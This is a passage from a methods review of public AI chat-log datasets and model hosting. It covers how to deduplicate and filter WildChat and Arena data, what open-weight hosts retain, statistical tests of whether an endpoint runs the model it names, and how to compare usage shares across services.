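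The site stayed open, and by August 2025 the collection had more than quadrupled. The dataset card, Deng's *WildChat-4.8M-Full* (2025), describes two versions. The open one leaves out every conversation that either of two automatic filters flagged as toxic. The full one includes them, but researchers have to apply for access and give a reason more specific than "for research purposes". Deng removed about 61,000 conversations from both versions because a filter had flagged them for sexual content involving minors.

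| Release | Size | Collected | Models | Recorded besides the text | License |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena conversations | 33,000 battles | April–June 2023 | 20 | Vote, user ID, language, time, safety tags | See download page |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million conversations | April–August 2023 | 25 | Language, safety tags | See download page |
| Arena 140K | About 140,000 battles | April–July 2025 | 53 | Vote, session, position in session, category tags | CC BY 4.0 |
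| WildChat | 1.04 million conversations | April 2023–April 2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 | Time, place, hashed address, browser, language, safety tags | AI2 ImpACT |
| WildChat-4.8M | 3.2 million open, 4.7 million on request | April 2023–July 2025 | Seven OpenAI model families | Same as WildChat | ODC-By for the open version |

### Removing duplicates, scripts and heavy users

It helps to look at the data before counting anything. *WildVis*, a free tool by Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), lets researchers search WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and see which topics cluster together. It shows a large cluster of prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Zheng and colleagues found that some clusters in LMSYS-Chat-1M consist largely of near-identical prompts, which scripts may have submitted in bulk, so a researcher looking for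 dangerous chemistry would do well to read fifty of the chemistry conversations before drawing any conclusion from their number.

Scripts are a much bigger problem in the enlarged WildChat. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, call a conversation "templated" if at least 100 conversations share its first 500 characters exactly. By this rule, 39% of the open version is templated. The most common template, with 200,698 copies, sets up a character called Zexy to chat with players of the game Blockman Go. Someone apparently connected a chatbot to WildChat to avoid paying OpenAI. Other templates are for translating recipes, sorting job advertisements or generating training data.

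Most of these came in huge bursts after September 2024. Removing the templates cut the bursts by more than half, but an implausible number of conversations and addresses remained, so Hicke and Tomlinson dropped everything after that month from their main analysis. That is probably right for a study of ordinary users, but it is a big loss because the dropped data includes all of the newest conversations. A researcher who needs recent data could keep it, apply a stricter rule for templates and report results with and without the suspicious weeks.

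A few addresses also account for many of the conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson removed any address that appeared in more than three countries, states or languages, and any with more than 161 conversations. This excluded 3,099 addresses (about 0.2%) and 677,000 conversations (21%). Some of these addresses probably belonged to universities or VPNs that many people share. One person also often has several addresses, since the address changes when they move from home to a café, so an address is only a rough stand-in for a person.

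Arena data needs different treatment because users often repeat prompts on purpose. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. The analysts converted each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and counted two prompts as duplicates if their similarity was at least 0.7 (1 would mean the same meaning). About 75% of each day's prompts had no duplicate on any earlier day. The share falls to 65% when the comparison includes earlier prompts from the same day, mostly because users ask several pairs of models the same question in a row.

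Greetings made up 2.1% of the prompts in Chatbot Arena. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) attributes this to first-time users typing "hello" and describes a step that removes the excess copies. Arena applies this step when it calculates rankings, so the published conversations may still contain the duplicates.

How much to remove depends on the research question. Zhao and colleagues found one *jailbreak* (a prompt meant to trick a model into breaking its rules) 3,903 times in WildChat, from 211 users. Standard cleaning would reduce those copies to a single prompt, and a limit on heavy users might remove some of the most persistent people. In a study of how jailbreaks spread, the number of users is the important result, and counting users instead of prompts preserves it while still dealing with the repetition.

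Studies that rely on the votes also need to check for unusual voters. Chiang and colleagues compare each new vote with how earlier users voted on the same two models, and flag a user whose votes, taken together, are too unlikely. They tried this on 25 users with repetitive or meaningless prompts (one sent "hi" a hundred times) and 25 normal users. A strict setting caught 13 of the bad users and wrongly flagged one normal user. A looser setting caught 21 but also flagged eight normal users, which seems too many for automatic removal.

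### Telling tests from real needs

Arena's users come partly to try out models, and the data doesn't record why anyone asked a question. A request for bomb instructions could come from someone who wants a bomb, but in an arena it more likely comes from someone who wants to see which model refuses. This makes the data nearly useless for estimating how many people want to build bombs, though it hardly matters for comparing how models respond, since the prompt is the same either way.

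Some test prompts are easy to recognize. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, large numbers of people in the arena asked how many r's are in "strawberry", a question that many models then got wrong. Researchers can remove well-known puzzles like this one, along with greetings and prompts that one user sends repeatedly on the same day. Arena found that questions from published benchmarks make up under 1% of prompts, so they are less of a concern.

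The remaining cases require judgment. Pasted error messages, drafts of real letters and follow-up questions about the user's own circumstances suggest a real need, while a short, self-contained prompt with a known answer suggests a test. One reasonable approach is to have two people label a few hundred conversations and check how often they agree before asking a language model to label the rest.

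Agreement may be low. Hicke and Tomlinson tried this for a simpler question, whether the model had completed the user's task, and agreed on only 62% of a sample of conversations. They disagreed mainly about conversations with no clear task, such as when a user says "Hi" and the model asks how it can help. A "failure rate" based on the automatic labels would therefore have partly measured how many conversations had no clear task. If two careful readers can't agree on what counts as a test, the honest result is a range, with one end counting all the doubtful cases as tests and the other counting none of them.

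### What filtering has hidden

The open version of WildChat-4.8M has about 3.2 million conversations and the full version 4.7 million, so the toxicity filters removed about a third. They remove a conversation if any message in it, from the user or the model, is flagged. The open version has therefore lost most jailbreaks and openly harmful requests, along with the model's refusals of them. A disproportionate share of the remaining refusals will be mistaken ones, so measuring refusals there will give a distorted picture of how the models behave.

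The filters also miss some toxic messages and flag some harmless ones. WildChat uses OpenAI's moderation service and an open-source program called Detoxify. In the original release, at least one of them flagged 10.5% of user messages, but both flagged only 3.7%. Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one filter had caught and judged most of them to be toxic, which suggests that each filter misses a lot. Some harmful text has presumably passed both filters and ended up in the open version.

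WildChat masks personal information and keeps the rest of the conversation, while LMSYS tried to remove any conversation that contained it. People are more likely to mention names, places and employers when they write about a divorce, a diagnosis or a quarrel at work, so LMSYS-Chat-1M probably has too few of the conversations that a study of emotional reliance on AI would need.

Chatbot Arena also discards conversations that contain a model's or company's name, to keep the models anonymous, and this could affect data on refusals. Early chatbots often began a refusal with a phrase such as "As an AI developed by OpenAI". If LMSYS ran this filter before it published the 2023 battles, the filter will have removed refusals from some developers' models more often than from others'. If a search of the released answers finds almost no company names, the filter ran.

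Researchers' own cleaning can have the same effect. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) began with WildChat's 1.04 million conversations and kept the 478,498 in English. It then dropped immediate refusals and anything tagged as adversarial, explicit or impossible to classify, and drew a random sample of 100,000 from the rest. The sample suits research on how ordinary conversations go wrong without anyone noticing, but not estimates of how often ChatGPT refuses, which would be close to zero because immediate refusals were removed. Publishing the number of conversations left after each step, as this study partly does, lets readers spot such problems.

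### How transcripts age

The models' answers are the first part of a transcript to go out of date. Most of the answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from Vicuna-13B, which almost nobody uses now. A model can also change without changing its name, even within one dataset. In WildChat's first two months, ChatGPT's messages were toxic more often than its users' messages. ChatGPT's rate then dropped sharply, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an OpenAI update on June 27, 2023. An average over the whole year would not accurately describe the model either before or after that update.

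The mix of models can also shift for reasons unrelated to users. WildChat had no GPT-4 traffic from July to October 2023 because the researchers had suspended the GPT-4 service to save money. In a chart of all WildChat conversations over those months, the effect of that budget decision would look like a change in user behavior.

Old prompts stay useful longer than old answers. Zheng and colleagues suggest sending the prompts to newer models and collecting new answers, which is cheap and gives every model the same test. This works well for the first message of a conversation, but later messages respond to what the old model wrote and may make no sense after a new answer. About 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one turn. Current models may also have trained on these datasets, which have been public for years, so a model that refuses a famous jailbreak from 2023 may just have learned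 that prompt.

People's requests change too. Arena prompts averaged 52 tokens in the release that ends in June 2023 and 95 in the data up to January 2024. In WildChat, Hicke and Tomlinson found that requests to write text rose from 23% to 55% of conversations between spring 2023 and late summer 2024, while simple factual questions fell from 32% to 17%. Individual users changed much less than the totals. In Microsoft's Bing Copilot, where Hicke and Tomlinson could identify users more reliably, the trends came mainly from newcomers who behaved differently from the start. An old transcript may therefore still be a fair guide to how its own users behave today, but not to how people who have arrived since behave.

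A researcher can roughly estimate how quickly a result goes out of date by calculating it separately for each month of the dataset. For example, if the share of medical questions stayed between 4% and 5% for two years, it may still be close to that now. If it doubled in that time, the latest figure is reliable only for the month it covers. This check doesn't help with agent use, because these datasets consist almost entirely of conversations that people typed into a chat window.

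## What hosts of open-weight models keep, and whether they run the model they name

Hosts of open-weight models publish far less than OpenRouter or the arenas, and most now promise not to keep the text of requests. A host that agrees to cooperate with a researcher may therefore have only metadata to share.

### What hosts keep

Together AI used to store prompts and answers unless a customer switched storage off, according to an older version of its *Privacy and security*. It now starts new organizations with storage off, though older customers may still have it on. With storage off, the company still keeps each request's token counts, model and time, along with any files that customers upload for training or bulk jobs, according to its *Zero data retention*.

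Fireworks and DeepInfra log metadata but, with some exceptions, hold text only in memory and only while they process a request. Fireworks' *Data handling* exempts the Responses API, which stores whole conversations for up to 30 days unless the customer opts out, though Fireworks often deletes them within about an hour. In *Data privacy*, DeepInfra reserves the right to log a small portion of requests for debugging or security.

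Groq's position is less clear. Groq told customers on its help forum that it discards prompts after answering, but its *Privacy Policy* doesn't cover data from API customers, which falls under a separate agreement. In another forum thread, *Data Privacy*, a customer objected that forum posts aren't legally binding, then found a clause in the terms of sale under which Groq keeps user data only to perform the service. This is worth checking against the current agreement.

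Hugging Face also forwards requests to other companies' hosts, without storing the prompts or answers. Its *Security & Compliance* describes debugging logs that are kept for up to 30 days and contain no user data, and refers customers to each host's own policy.

None of these five companies trains on customers' text by default, and none of these documents mentions publishing information about usage. The best public figures for individual hosts are probably the token counts on OpenRouter's model pages, which cover only the traffic OpenRouter sends to those hosts.

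The reasons are mostly commercial. Many customers are businesses with legal or contractual limits on where their text can go. Hosts also sell the same models, so a customer who dislikes one host's data policy can get the same model from another. On OpenRouter, a customer can use one setting to exclude every host that retains text. If OpenRouter can't establish a host's policy, it assumes the host keeps the text and trains on it. A host that published use by model would also show competitors which models are worth running.

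Anthropic requires business customers to accept 30 days of data storage for its most capable models. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic expected this to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. Anthropic controls who may sell Claude, so customers can't avoid the rule by switching to another host. But if a small host of DeepSeek's models imposed the same rule, its customers could switch to another host of those models.

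OpenRouter lists open-weight models on Vertex, Google's cloud AI service, as having "safety retention" terms, so Google may keep some text that a smaller host would have discarded.

### Why the missing records matter

The developer of an open-weight model can't see how it's used on other companies' machines, so the host may be the only company able to notice if many customers start using the model to plan cyberattacks.

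A host that keeps no text can still screen each request as it arrives, but some misuse is visible only across several requests. Axios quotes an example from Aleah Houze of OpenAI in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in a separate conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question alone could come from a system administrator. A host that kept only metadata would know only that one account had sent two requests and how long each was.

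OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that looks for misuse across related interactions without giving OpenAI the text. The text stays on the customer's computers, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys that the customer controls, and OpenAI receives only a narrow safety signal. OpenAI built this for its own business customers. A host could presumably build something similar, but it would have to pay for it while competing on price.

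Use on private hardware leaves no central record. Download counts are a poor substitute, since one download might serve a thousand employees or never be run. As with OpenRouter's data, the gap is probably widest for small models. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) point out in *Model Equality Testing* that most people who want to use Llama 3.1 405B, a very large model from Meta, have to go through a host. Host records should therefore cover a larger share of the use of big models than of small ones.

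Hosts' records probably also miss a disproportionate amount of misuse, because someone who has retrained a model not to refuse requests has a good reason to run it privately. The records can show that a kind of misuse happens, but finding few cases in them is weak evidence that it's rare.

### How the same model can behave differently

A researcher who compares models through hosts needs to know whether each *endpoint* (one host's version of one model) runs the model the host names. It may not, and even the right model can behave differently depending on how the host runs it.

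To save memory and money, hosts often round a model's parameters to fewer bits, which is called *quantization*. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b. The six with 8-bit or "Turbo" labels scored 5.5 points lower on one math test and 9 points lower on another than the 13 with 16-bit labels. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rounding. OpenAI released most of the model's parameters at about 4 bits, so 16-bit isn't the original precision, and the cheaper 8-bit and "Turbo" endpoints may differ in other ways. Together AI now says it runs models at full precision, but *Token Arena* places one of its "Turbo" endpoints in the 8-bit group.

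The text a host puts around the prompt also affects the answers. Models are trained with particular markers between the instructions, the user's message and the model's answer, an arrangement called a *chat template*. A host that gets the template wrong will still return answers, but they may be worse or just different. Hosts can also add a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that comes before the user's message. One extra sentence about being a safe assistant could plausibly raise the refusal rate without any change to the model. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a scan of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter in which 44% departed from the official template, some because of hidden system prompts.

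Hosts can also differ in whether the model reasons before it answers. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) checked 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash under default settings. The model reasoned on nearly every call at 11 of them, never at three, and on 38% of calls at the remaining one. Researchers studying refusals through two of these hosts could easily mistake that difference for a property of the model.

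Arena data has the same problem. *compar:IA* (2026) describes an arena run by the French government, where open-weight models at first had no system prompt while closed models usually had one. The arena later made its policy more consistent, but the older votes may reflect the difference. Some of its hosts may also have served models at lower precision without saying so.

### Model Equality Testing

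Gao, Liang and Guestrin turned the question of whether an endpoint runs the named model into a statistical test, which works roughly like this:

1. Choose a set of prompts. The main set was 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, which the model had to continue.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from the endpoint and ten from a trusted copy of the model, with the same randomness setting.
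3. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and count the positions at which they have the same character.
4. Calculate a distance: the average similarity between two trusted answers, plus the average similarity between two endpoint answers, minus twice the average similarity between one of each.
5. Find out how large a distance chance alone produces, for example by shuffling the answers between the two groups and recalculating many times.

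Suppose, using invented numbers, that two trusted answers match at 8% of positions on average, two endpoint answers at 10%, and one of each at 7%. The distance is 0.08 + 0.10 − 2 × 0.07 = 0.04. If the two sources were the same, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. In trials with known changes, such as quantization or hidden watermarks, the test had a median detection rate of 77%.

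Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine hosts in summer 2024. They compared each endpoint with both a 32-bit and a 16-bit copy of the model and flagged it only if it differed from both. Eleven failed: all four from Perplexity, three of Amazon's four, two from Groq, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Every endpoint from Microsoft, DeepInfra and Together AI passed. The researchers disclose that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, and they say no host saw the results before publication.

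A host can fail the test without having swapped the model or giving worse answers. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but the difference seems to have been mainly that its answers were less varied, which a different randomness setting could have caused. On coding problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. The results are also more than two years old, so they are weak evidence about these hosts today.

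### When an honest host fails

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a later method that checks where an endpoint's answer ranks among answers from a local copy of the model. It needs that copy, so it works only for open-weight models.

Wang and colleagues showed that adding a system prompt often makes both tests flag a model whose parameters haven't changed. They took five small models and added one of three system prompts: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant.", or about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. Model Equality Testing flagged 10 of the 15 combinations, and the rank-based test flagged eight. With only the single space added, three of the five models failed Model Equality Testing.

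Their alternative offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three different calendars, and records which one it picks. This test flagged only one of the 15 combinations and told apart all 630 pairs of different models in their collection. On nine real endpoints, it passed seven, while Model Equality Testing passed one and the rank-based test passed two, but nobody outside the hosts knows which verdicts were right. *CertClaim* (2026) objects that the tool test still relies on a single reference setup, so a host that changes its system prompt or randomness setting might fail it too.

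These failures are false alarms if the researcher only wants to know whether a host swapped the model. But a hidden system prompt could change refusal rates, so the more sensitive test is better for a researcher comparing them. A host can pass the tool test and still be using such a prompt.

### How often hosts swap the model

Parikh identifies the model behind an endpoint from its one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". Parikh put 96 of these requests to 94 models several times each. One model may say "petrichor" where most say "lavender", and it will tend to repeat that answer. For each model, the method adds up the logarithms of how frequently it gave each of the endpoint's answers, with a small correction for answers it never gave, and then picks the model with the highest total. With forty answers, it picked the right model 92.5% of the time.

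In October 2026 Parikh applied this to 96 endpoints of 13 open-weight models on OpenRouter, for $7.20 in total. Ninety-two matched the model they named. One of the other four probably ran the right model, Kimi K2.5, with reasoning switched off. Two remain unresolved, including Mistral's own endpoint for one of its models.

The fourth endpoint, sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, was almost certainly running Google's Gemma 4. Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidates for the source of the endpoint's answers. In two of three tries, the endpoint's output identified the model as Gemma 4. The endpoint billed 20, 43 and 24 tokens for three test messages, the same as Gemma's other hosts, while Maverick's other hosts billed 15, 40 and 21. The host replied that it was running Meta's official 8-bit release but didn't address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts from its own records, and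 the endpoint disappeared from OpenRouter's listings within a week of Parikh's report.

On the day of the audit, the one bad endpoint among the 96 apparently received four of ten calls to Maverick that left the choice of host to OpenRouter. Ten calls is a tiny sample, but anyone testing Maverick through OpenRouter's default settings that day could have attributed many of Gemma's answers to Meta. OpenRouter's usage figures presumably counted that traffic as Maverick's too.

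The drop from 11 failures in 31 to four in 96 doesn't show that hosts improved, because Model Equality Testing looks for any difference from the original, while Parikh's main test only identifies the closest known model. When Parikh compared each endpoint with other hosts of the same model, 22 of the 96 stood out. So outright swaps seem to be rare on OpenRouter and smaller differences common. A host could also cheat by recognizing the published questions and sending them to the genuine model, which Parikh hasn't tested.

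Stronger proof requires the host's help. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents another test that uses only the model's answers, and contrasts it with a scheme called TOPLOC. In TOPLOC, the host commits to compressed codes of the model's internal activity, which a checker can later use to detect a change of model, prompt or precision.

Unofficial resellers of closed models are much worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 services that resell models such as GPT-5 without documenting where their answers come from, often to people in countries the developers don't serve. These services had been used in 187 papers. The team tested 24 endpoints at three of the services, and 11 failed an identity check. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In a controlled trial, the check wrongly flagged 3% of genuine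 endpoints, so false alarms can't explain most of the failures.

The resellers' safety results differed from the official providers' in both directions. Under one jailbreak method, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google and about 0.67 through all three resellers. Under another, GPT-5 mini scored 0.02 through OpenAI and 0.04 through one reseller. A paper based on these services might therefore have made a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Zhang and colleagues don't count OpenRouter among these resellers because it discloses where it sends requests.

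### Checks before a comparison

For a study that sends new prompts to open-weight models, these results suggest a fairly cheap routine:

1. Fix the host for each model, switch off automatic fallback to other hosts, and save the host's name and stated precision with every answer.
2. Set reasoning and randomness explicitly.
3. Send a short system prompt of your own, the same for every model. This sometimes replaces the host's hidden one. In Parikh's audit it removed the extra tokens at the Kimi endpoint but not at the Mistral or DeepSeek ones.
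4. Compare the billed input tokens with the count from the official template, or with other hosts of the same model. A constant surplus suggests hidden text, though hosts don't always bill for it.
5. Ask about forty one-word questions at the start and end of the study, in case the endpoint changes.
6. Run part of the real test on a second host. If one model's refusal rate differs between hosts by 6 points, a 5-point gap between two models doesn't mean much.

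Most of these checks need live access to the endpoint, so a researcher working with old transcripts or usage totals usually has to trust that the model named is the one that ran.

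## How the users differ, and how to allow for it

Programming made up more than half of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025, but only about 4% of ChatGPT's messages between May 2024 and June 2025. Both figures may be right, since part of the gap comes from counting tokens instead of messages and part comes from differences between the users. A researcher who wants to apply a finding from OpenRouter or an arena to a mainstream product has to adjust first for the difference in units and then for the difference in users.

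### What people do on each service

The main study of ChatGPT use is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. In its sample of messages from May 2024 to June 2025, an average of 4.2% concerned programming, 1.9% relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% games and role play, according to the summary in United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. More than three quarters were for practical guidance, writing or information. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in the year to June 2025, according to Harvard's D3, a research institute.

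Anthropic's Economic Index is the best source on Claude usage. The March 2026 report (Anthropic, 2026) covers one week in February, and the June report (Anthropic, 2026) covers the spring. The June figures combine ordinary chats with Cowork, an agent product.

| Service and period | Unit | Programming | Role play | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, all models, late 2025 | Tokens | Over 50% | About 15% | Aubakirova and Midha; role play from Demirer and colleagues |
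| OpenRouter, open-weight models, 2025 | Tokens | 15–20% | About 52% | Aubakirova and Midha |
| ChatGPT, May 2024 to June 2025 | Messages | 4.2% | 0.4%, with games | United Nations University |
| Claude.ai, February 2026 | Conversations | 35%, all computer and mathematical tasks | No separate figure | Anthropic, March |
| Claude chat and Cowork, spring 2026 | Conversations | About 17%, code and other technical outputs | No separate figure | Anthropic, June |

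The two Claude rows differ by a factor of two, although they come from the same company only a few months apart. Some of the fall may be real, because coding has been moving from the chat product to Claude Code. But the March report classifies conversations by task, while the June report classifies them by the main thing Claude produced. If someone asks why a program crashes and gets three paragraphs in reply, the conversation probably counts as a computer task in the March report and an "explanation" in the June one.

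Other companies' categories don't match either. According to *Where can AI be used?* (2026), Anthropic matches conversations to job tasks from O*NET, an American database of occupations, while Microsoft and OpenAI match them to broader work activities from the same database. OpenAI also uses 24 categories of its own. OpenRouter's 2025 topic tree differs from all of these, so a difference of a few percentage points between any two services means very little.

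The best solution is to run one classifier on both sets of conversations. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an academic study done with Anthropic, shows that this is practical. Anthropic ran its internal analysis tool on 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026, and the team also tried some of the same questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations. Before sharing the Claude.ai data, Anthropic removed the conversations that broke its usage policies, which were fewer than 5% of the total. This matters for safety research because a kind of misuse that made up 3% of real conversations could be missing entirely.

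Mainstream products also differ from each other. In February 2026, 42% of Claude.ai conversations were personal and 12% were coursework, so 54% were unrelated to a job. Eight months earlier, 73% of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to a job. "Mainstream users" is too vague a target for a careful estimate, so it's better to name one product and one period.

Outsiders can't check most of these company figures. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo describes the AI Observatory, an attempt to change that by pooling 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets and comparing them with the companies' reports. The people in those datasets had agreed to share their conversations, so if the data disagree with a company's report, the report could be wrong or these people could just be unusual.

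### Converting tokens to requests

The OpenRouter rows in the table count tokens, so they give programming a larger share than a count of requests would. Aubakirova and Midha put programming requests at three to four times the length of "general-purpose" prompts. If 50 of every 100 units of text are programming, and each programming request is three units long while every other request is one, there are 50 / 3 = 16.7 programming requests and 50 others. Programming is then 50% of the text but 16.7 / 66.7 = 25% of requests. At four units per programming request, it is 12.5 / 62.5 = 20%.

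For any token share *s* and length ratio *r*, the request share is

(*s* / *r*) / (*s* / *r* + 1 − *s*).

The study is ambiguous about *r*, because the text compares programming prompts with general-purpose ones, while the chart compares them with the overall average, which includes programming. If the ratio is to the overall average, the request share is *s* / *r*, or 12.5–17%. Two other numbers in the study fit this reading somewhat better, since coding prompts routinely exceed 20,000 tokens and the average prompt is a little over 6,000, a ratio of just over three. Programming was therefore probably between an eighth and a quarter of requests.

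When someone types one instruction to a coding agent, the agent may send the model dozens of requests, each counted separately. Anthropic notes the same problem in its own API data, where Claude Code splits a job into smaller calls that the classifier labels as separate tasks. As an invented example, suppose 250 of 1,000 requests are for programming and a coding agent sends 20 requests per typed instruction. Those 250 requests come from about 12 instructions. If each of the other 750 requests comes from one typed message, programming is only 1.6% of what people typed. Programming could therefore account for half of all tokens but a smaller share of typed instructions than on ChatGPT. That depends on the number of requests per instruction, which the study doesn't give.

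The same arithmetic applies within a mainstream product. Anthropic reports that, among work conversations on Claude, building an app uses more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth of the median. An app conversation therefore uses about 15 times as many tokens as an explanation. If Claude had equal numbers of the two, apps would account for roughly 94% of their combined tokens.

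Researchers don't need the assumed ratio for recent data. OpenRouter's Data API gives each task's share of sampled requests and of tokens, and the category pages that Demirer and colleagues collected for 2025 include counts of both. The only remaining step is converting requests to people's messages, which requires either transcripts or an assumption.

### The same developer on and off OpenRouter

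Some of the difference between OpenRouter and ChatGPT could come from the models, since OpenRouter offers hundreds and people may use each for what it does best. Comparing one developer's models in both places removes most of that effect.

OpenAI is the clearest case. In late 2025 programming made up 29% of the tokens that its models handled on OpenRouter, nearly seven times programming's 4.2% share of ChatGPT messages. At a length ratio of three to four, 29% of tokens comes to 7–12% of requests, depending on how one reads the ratio. The difference in units therefore accounts for more than half of the gap, but programming's share is still roughly two to three times as high on OpenRouter as in ChatGPT. This assumes that the length ratio for all models also holds for OpenAI's, which nobody outside OpenRouter can check from the study. The 4.2% is also an average over more than a year. Chatterji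 and colleagues found that programming, mathematics and data analysis together had fallen to about 5% of messages by mid-2025, so the remaining gap in late 2025 was probably larger.

"Technology" accounted for another 29% of OpenAI's tokens on OpenRouter. Adding this to programming would probably overstate the amount of technical work, because Aubakirova and Midha found that about 65% of the technology category consists of "intelligent assistants" and productivity software. An office assistant that drafts emails could easily fall into this category.

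For Anthropic's models, programming and technology together made up more than 80% of tokens on OpenRouter, and role play was a very small share. Even if those requests were four times as long as the others, they would still be more than half of all requests. On Claude.ai, computer and mathematical tasks were 35% of conversations. The gap between the two platforms is therefore probably real, although the periods and categories differ. An estimate of how often people ask Claude about their health, for example, would be far too low if it used OpenRouter data without adjustment.

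Science also fell from more than half of OpenAI's tokens on OpenRouter early in 2025 to under 15% by the end of the year. Millions of people probably didn't lose interest in science that fast. A few large apps could have caused the swing by arriving, leaving or changing their wording, and so could the labels. On Claude.ai, the largest change Anthropic reported in the balance of work, personal use and coursework between November 2025 and February 2026 was 7 percentage points, partly because of school holidays.

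The open-weight developers differ from each other at least as much. Role play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's tokens, while programming made up 40–60% of the tokens for Qwen, Alibaba's model family. So an average for "Chinese open-weight models" combines two very different groups of users.

### Why the users differ

Demirer and colleagues describe OpenRouter's main customers as app developers, disproportionately young companies and startups. Those apps' users may be ordinary people, but they reach a model through OpenRouter only if a startup has built something for them. This favors uses that make a good standalone product, such as a coding agent or a role-play companion. Someone who wants to know whether two medicines interact is more likely to ask a general chatbot.

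Companies' content rules also affect who uses their products. Aubakirova and Midha suggest that role play is so common on open-weight models partly because content filters constrain them less. If so, people whose stories a mainstream product refuses have a reason to go elsewhere, leaving behind those whose stories it accepts. Role play on ChatGPT would then differ from role play on OpenRouter in content as well as amount, and a misuse rate measured on one wouldn't apply to the other.

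Price matters to router users in a way it doesn't to people with free or flat-rate ChatGPT accounts. Demirer and colleagues report that open-weight models on OpenRouter cost about 90% less than closed models that do equally well on tests. They estimate that when a host cuts its price for a model by 10%, its traffic in that model rises by about 11%, though some of this is OpenRouter's software choosing the cheaper host. The average price customers pay also varies widely by task. In late 2025 it was $1.40 per million prompt tokens for search engine optimization and $0.17 for translation. A sample of only cheap models will therefore include a lot of translation and role play, while a sample of expensive ones will have more programming.

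Free offers can change a model's users within days. For most of 2025, programming often exceeded 80% of the tokens that xAI's models handled on OpenRouter. In late November the mix suddenly broadened to include more technology, role play and academic work. Aubakirova and Midha link this to xAI giving a model away through some consumer apps, which probably brought in many people who weren't developers. Anyone comparing refusals by xAI's models in October and December could easily mistake this change in users for a change in the models. The safest approach is to find the dates of any free period and report the data from it separately.

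Much coding never reaches a router either. People who use Claude Code usually connect straight to Anthropic, often on a monthly subscription that costs a heavy user less than paying by the token. OpenRouter therefore misses some of the most popular coding products, yet programming still makes up a larger share of its use than of ChatGPT's. Its programmers probably include more people who like to switch between models, or who use whichever one is free that week. Routers also miss small models that run on people's own computers. Many of these models probably do narrow jobs such as summarizing or translating, according to *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*.

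Arenas and free chat sites attract a different group of users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) infers that WildChat's users were more technical and more "online" than average because its pages were on Hugging Face. Anthropic instead criticizes public datasets for leaning toward casual use. These claims could both be true, since people with technical jobs may also use a free chatbot for casual purposes such as writing fan fiction.

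Heavy users are another problem. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes ChatGPT histories that people donated for research. Donors averaged several hundred conversations each, while WildChat had 1.8 per user. The true gap is smaller, because the researchers accepted only donors with at least 100 conversations and one person in WildChat often appears as several addresses. But most of WildChat's "users" appear only once or twice, so the dataset is a poor source on anything that develops over months, such as growing dependence on a chatbot.

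None of the public collections is a random sample of people's use of AI. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says this of the collections it studies, and compares patterns across several of them. One of these, ShareChat, contains conversations that people chose to share by public link, and people rarely share something that embarrasses them. In WildChat, people didn't pick out individual conversations to publish. A pattern that appears in both is therefore more likely to be general than one found in only one of them.

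### Language and region

English made up 83% of OpenRouter's tokens in the year to November 2025, followed by Chinese at 5% and Russian at 2.5%. In Arena's data from mid-2025, just over half of the prompts were in English. Arena's data is therefore much better for comparing how models behave in other languages, even though it's far smaller.

The 83% may overstate how many of OpenRouter's users write in English. Detection works on the prompt, which usually includes the app maker's instructions. If a programmer types in Portuguese to a coding agent that adds 10,000 tokens of English instructions, the request will probably count as English. Thai had 1.03% of tokens and Spanish 1.43%, although Spanish has many times more speakers. One or two popular Thai apps could explain Thai's relatively high share, as could tokenizers that split Thai into more tokens.

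The United States leads on both OpenRouter and Claude.ai. Singapore, Germany and China come next on OpenRouter, based on billing addresses, while Anthropic listed India, Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea as the next largest users of Claude.ai in January 2026. Some of the difference doesn't reflect demand, since Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China and many companies pay from Singapore. India's absence from the top of OpenRouter's list is harder to explain this way. Someone in Delhi who uses a free chatbot has no billing address on OpenRouter, and if she uses an app built on OpenRouter, her tokens count toward the country where the app's maker is billed.

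### What the Azure data confirm

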